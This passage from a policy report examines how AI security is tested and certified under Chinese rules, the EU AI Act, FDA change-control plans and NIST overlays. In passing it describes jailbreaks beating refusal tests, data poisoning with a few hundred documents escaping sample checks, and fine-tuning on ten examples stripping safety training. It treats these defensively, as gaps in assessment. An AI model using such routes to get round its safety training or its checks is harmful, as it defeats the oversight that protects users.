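| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

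The assessor checks the answers to the test questions by human reading, keywords and a classifier. Each check has a minimum of 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 90%. The provider has to draw the questions from a bank of at least 2,000 that covers 31 risks, which range from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination, infringement of privacy and unfair business practices.

The numbers are statistically reasonable. A service that gives acceptable answers to 88% of such questions has only about a 3% chance of passing a 1,000-question test, while one at 92% has a 99% chance. The 300-question tests are less precise. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse would still pass about one time in ten. Using the two refusal tests together is a particularly good idea, because a developer can't pass both by making the model refuse everything.

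The tests mostly measure whether a service produces forbidden content when someone asks for it. The sample sizes fix how many questions the assessor asks, but not how much effort goes into disguising them. A model that refuses 98% of plain questions may still fail every time against a public jailbreak. The provider also writes its own question bank, so it could choose easy questions or train the model on them. The assessor has to decide what counts as "acceptable", so two assessors can get different pass rates from identical answers.

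The data check would rarely reveal poisoning. A random sample of 4,000 documents has about a 0.6% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones in the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used. Even if the sample included one and a reader recognised it, 99.98% of the sample would still be acceptable, so the data would pass. Such a quota suits material whose harm is proportional to its quantity, such as abusive text, but not an attack that needs so few documents.

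Even so, Chinese providers know in advance what they have to do and regulators can compare companies, neither of which is true when a European provider sets its own threshold.

### When the system changes

Under European product safety law, a manufacturer is expected to assess a product, place it on the market and keep making it the same way. *prEN 18286* (2025), CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on quality management, explains that the AI Act is part of this system. But an AI system may change every week, and the company responsible for it may not notice.

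Companies that rent a model are the most exposed to changes in it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. Part of the drop reflected a change in how the model responded to the prompt, so the drop doesn't show that the model had become generally worse. But a customer who had tested a product on the March version and then received the June version would have been relying on an outdated result.

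Customers also change models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the safety training, but less. A deployer can therefore invalidate the provider's test results without meaning to.

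Under the AI Act, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment after making a substantial modification to a high-risk system that is already on the market. A modification is substantial if it alters the intended purpose the provider assessed, or if the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems. If someone else makes such a modification, that person or company takes on the duties of a provider.

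Take a bank that uses a high-risk system to decide who gets a loan:

| Change | Consequence under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The provider retrains the system every month, as its assessed documentation describes | No new assessment |
| The provider switches to a different base model without having planned for it, and accuracy falls below the required level | New assessment by the provider |
| The bank fine-tunes the system on its own customers, and the system no longer meets the requirements | The bank becomes the provider and has to assess the system |
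| The company behind a rented base model updates it without notice | The same rule applies, but the provider first has to discover the change |

The rule is circular in practice, because a provider often can't tell whether a change affects compliance without repeating the tests. Judging this is even harder if the original requirement set no threshold. For example, if a system is only required to be appropriately robust, a fall in robust accuracy from 60% to 55% may or may not affect compliance.

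Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is easy to check, and it spares thousands of small companies the duties of a model developer. But computing power is a poor measure of risk, as the ten examples of Qi and colleagues show. The home-networking company's adapter would also fall far below the threshold, however much it changed the model's behavior.

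Tests after an update cost money, so a standard has to specify which events require them. prEN 18282 has a clause on "life cycle triggers", which presumably lists such events, but the clause's text isn't free to read. The update principle in ETSI EN 304 223 treats a major update as a new version that needs fresh security testing, but doesn't define "major". A workable list could name observable events, such as new weights, a new system prompt, a new tool, or a change in the version name that a rented model returns.

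### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has developed the most complete solution so far. Congress gave it the power in 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. If the manufacturer later makes a change that the plan covers, and follows the plan, it doesn't need to apply again. A plan has three parts:

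- a description of the modifications, which should be few and specific enough to test;
- a modification protocol, which covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a manufacturer has a program that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new types of scanner. The protocol might require a separate test set with images from each scanner. It might also set minimums for the share of collapsed lungs the program finds and the share of healthy patients it clears. If a retrained version falls below either minimum, the manufacturer doesn't release it. A new function, such as looking for tumours, would be outside the plan and need a new application.

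Manufacturers propose the acceptance criteria in these plans, but the FDA decides whether to accept them before any retraining, so a company can't loosen them after seeing a disappointing result.

The method would carry over fairly well to the home-networking agent. A plan could let the company retrain its adapter every month on new router manuals while keeping the base model and the list of tools unchanged. Before each release, the company would test accuracy and run a fixed number of prompt-injection attempts, including some that use newly published techniques. It would keep the previous version ready to restore if needed.

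The plan should compare every update with the version the assessor approved, rather than with the previous one. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the one before, the twelfth could be 12 points worse than the approved version. The company also needs new test questions from time to time, because it will gradually adapt the model to a test set that it uses every month.

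If a company has to block a new jailbreak overnight, the right fix may fall outside the changes approved in its plan, because the plan can't anticipate every attack. The company therefore needs an emergency procedure that lets it make the repair first and complete the full assessment soon after.

Under the AI Act, if a high-risk system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the assessed documentation don't count as substantial modifications. But the Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems do their own conformity assessments, so the same provider would write the change plan, approve it and decide whether each update complied. A harmonised standard could at least specify what a plan should contain, as the FDA's guidance does. Continuous learning remains the hardest case, because people have no time to review each version of a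 system that updates itself after every transaction before customers use it.

### The European timetable

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. prEN 18282 was due to enter its enquiry on 27 August 2025 but entered it on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. German experts and companies could comment until 15 July.

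In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes how a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. If national members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, the committee can publish it without a formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version.

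This is a disadvantage for tests and thresholds, because an expert who points out during the enquiry that a draft allows testing with a weak attack may have to wait until the second edition for a correction, while companies use the first to claim conformity. CEN and CENELEC reply that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that the measure is temporary. The Commission could refuse to cite a standard with a serious defect, although its review focuses on whether the standard matches the law.

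By October 2026 only one harmonised standard was ready, EN 18286 on quality management. It covers how a company organises its work, a subject in which committees have decades of experience. The Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. The European Commission says this presumption puts the burden on the authorities to disprove conformity. A provider gets no such presumption for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, which Article 15 covers.

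The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reports that the duties were postponed because the standards were late and several countries had been slow to designate authorities and the outside bodies that carry out assessments.

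Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that lawmakers chose fixed dates that don't depend on the standards. If a standard isn't ready, the duty still applies, and each provider has to work out for itself what Article 15 requires. The Commission may also write its own common specifications if the standards don't appear.

CEN and CENELEC were about to start the enquiry for EN 18286 in October 2025, and the Commission cited the standard a year later. At that speed, prEN 18282 could be ready by the middle of 2027. The robustness standard would have to enter its enquiry around the end of 2026 to be ready by December 2027, and the German project for it began only in August. The committee also plans a report on how these standards fit together, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* states that the report will contain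 no requirements.

A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date falls under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though stricter rules apply to systems that public authorities use. Companies therefore do not have to reassess everything at once, but they have a reason to put off major improvements, possibly including those that would make a system more secure.

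### NIST's profiles and overlays

NIST is building on catalogues that American organisations already use. Its Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes for organisations to achieve, and a profile selects and ranks those outcomes for a particular purpose. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a profile for AI, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. A profile helps managers decide what to do first, but it isn't a test of conformity.

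NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 contains hundreds of security controls, many with blanks for the organisation to fill in. Control CA-8, for instance, requires penetration testing but leaves blanks for how often and on which systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by adding or removing controls, filling in blanks and explaining how to apply them. An overlay for agents could require penetration tests of the complete agent, including its tools, every three months and after each change of model. Assessors use a companion document, SP 800-53A, which lists what to read, whom to interview and what to test. They record each finding as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied".

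In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five situations: using generative AI, using predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents, and developing AI. A committee can revise the overlay for agents without reopening the one for predictive models, which is useful because methods mature at different speeds. The blanks also show who chose each value, which a phrase such as "appropriate level" does not.

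Filling in the blanks in CA-8 sets how often testers attack the system, but not how well it must resist. The overlays are also voluntary for private companies and give no presumption of conformity with any law, so NIST can publish them as unfinished drafts. Federal agencies, however, must follow SP 800-53, so a completed overlay could become a practical requirement for their suppliers.

### The dispute over thresholds

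In a January 2023 *Lawfare* article, *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist*, Hadrien Pouget argued that standards committees could not just write down established practice, because researchers didn't know how to make many AI systems robust or prove that they were. The committees could write vague standards, which would leave companies to judge themselves, or strict ones, which many useful systems would fail. ENISA's experts had similar doubts.

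A committee that waits for better science avoids giving official approval to a bad test. The defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 had all passed their inventors' own tests, and might have been certified under a standard written the year before. But companies sell AI systems in the meantime, and without an official standard, each assessor uses a private one that outsiders can't criticise.

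The JRC favours process rules that require providers to choose their metrics by stated criteria and justify them. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues defend a related approach for the most capable models in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They would begin with broad principles, have regulators closely supervise how developers apply them, and make the rules more specific as experience grows. They argue that specific rules set too early may go out of date or encourage box-ticking. The approach depends on capable supervision, because without it developers decide for themselves what the principles require.

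Setting numerical thresholds early lets people contest them. A critic can show that a 90% pass mark is too low or that the questions are too easy, and the committee can correct either. China's 2024 document became a national standard the following year. The usual objection is that companies will optimise for the number and neglect what it is meant to measure. Tests on language models support this objection, since several defences resisted nearly all fixed attacks but failed against adaptive ones.

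The three positions are partly compatible, because each suits different parts of a standard. Nobody can yet justify a single maximum attack success rate for all AI systems, but a committee could already set the minimum number of attempts, the confidence level, the hours of expert attack and a requirement that developers report every failed test. Providers would still set the final threshold for their product, but they would have to publish it before the test, as manufacturers do for the FDA. Waiting makes most sense for methods such as proofs of a model's training history, which researchers have tried only on small models.

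### Who is competent to judge

Assessors need more skill to apply flexible criteria than fixed ones. Anyone can check whether 900 of 1,000 answers passed, but only a specialist will notice that a developer chose the wrong step size for an attack. In 2023, ENISA's experts found no adequate standard for assessors' skills. ISO and IEC have since published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. It fills part of the gap, but an auditor who can judge a company's procedures may not be able to attack its model successfully. The European framework for conformity assessment, prEN 18285, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's list.

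Laboratories in other fields prove their skill through comparison tests, in which an organiser sends them all the same sample. For AI, an organiser could give ten laboratories the same agent with several hidden weaknesses, the same information and a week to test it. If some find five weaknesses and others none, their certificates don't mean the same thing. The comparison would also show how repeatable the test method is, which a committee needs to know before it sets a threshold.

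For the uses listed in the AI Act, a provider normally needs an outside assessor only for biometric systems, and it can assess even those itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Once the standards are in place, the companies that build AI systems will therefore make most of the judgements about whether those systems are secure enough, and the authorities will have to find mistakes afterwards.
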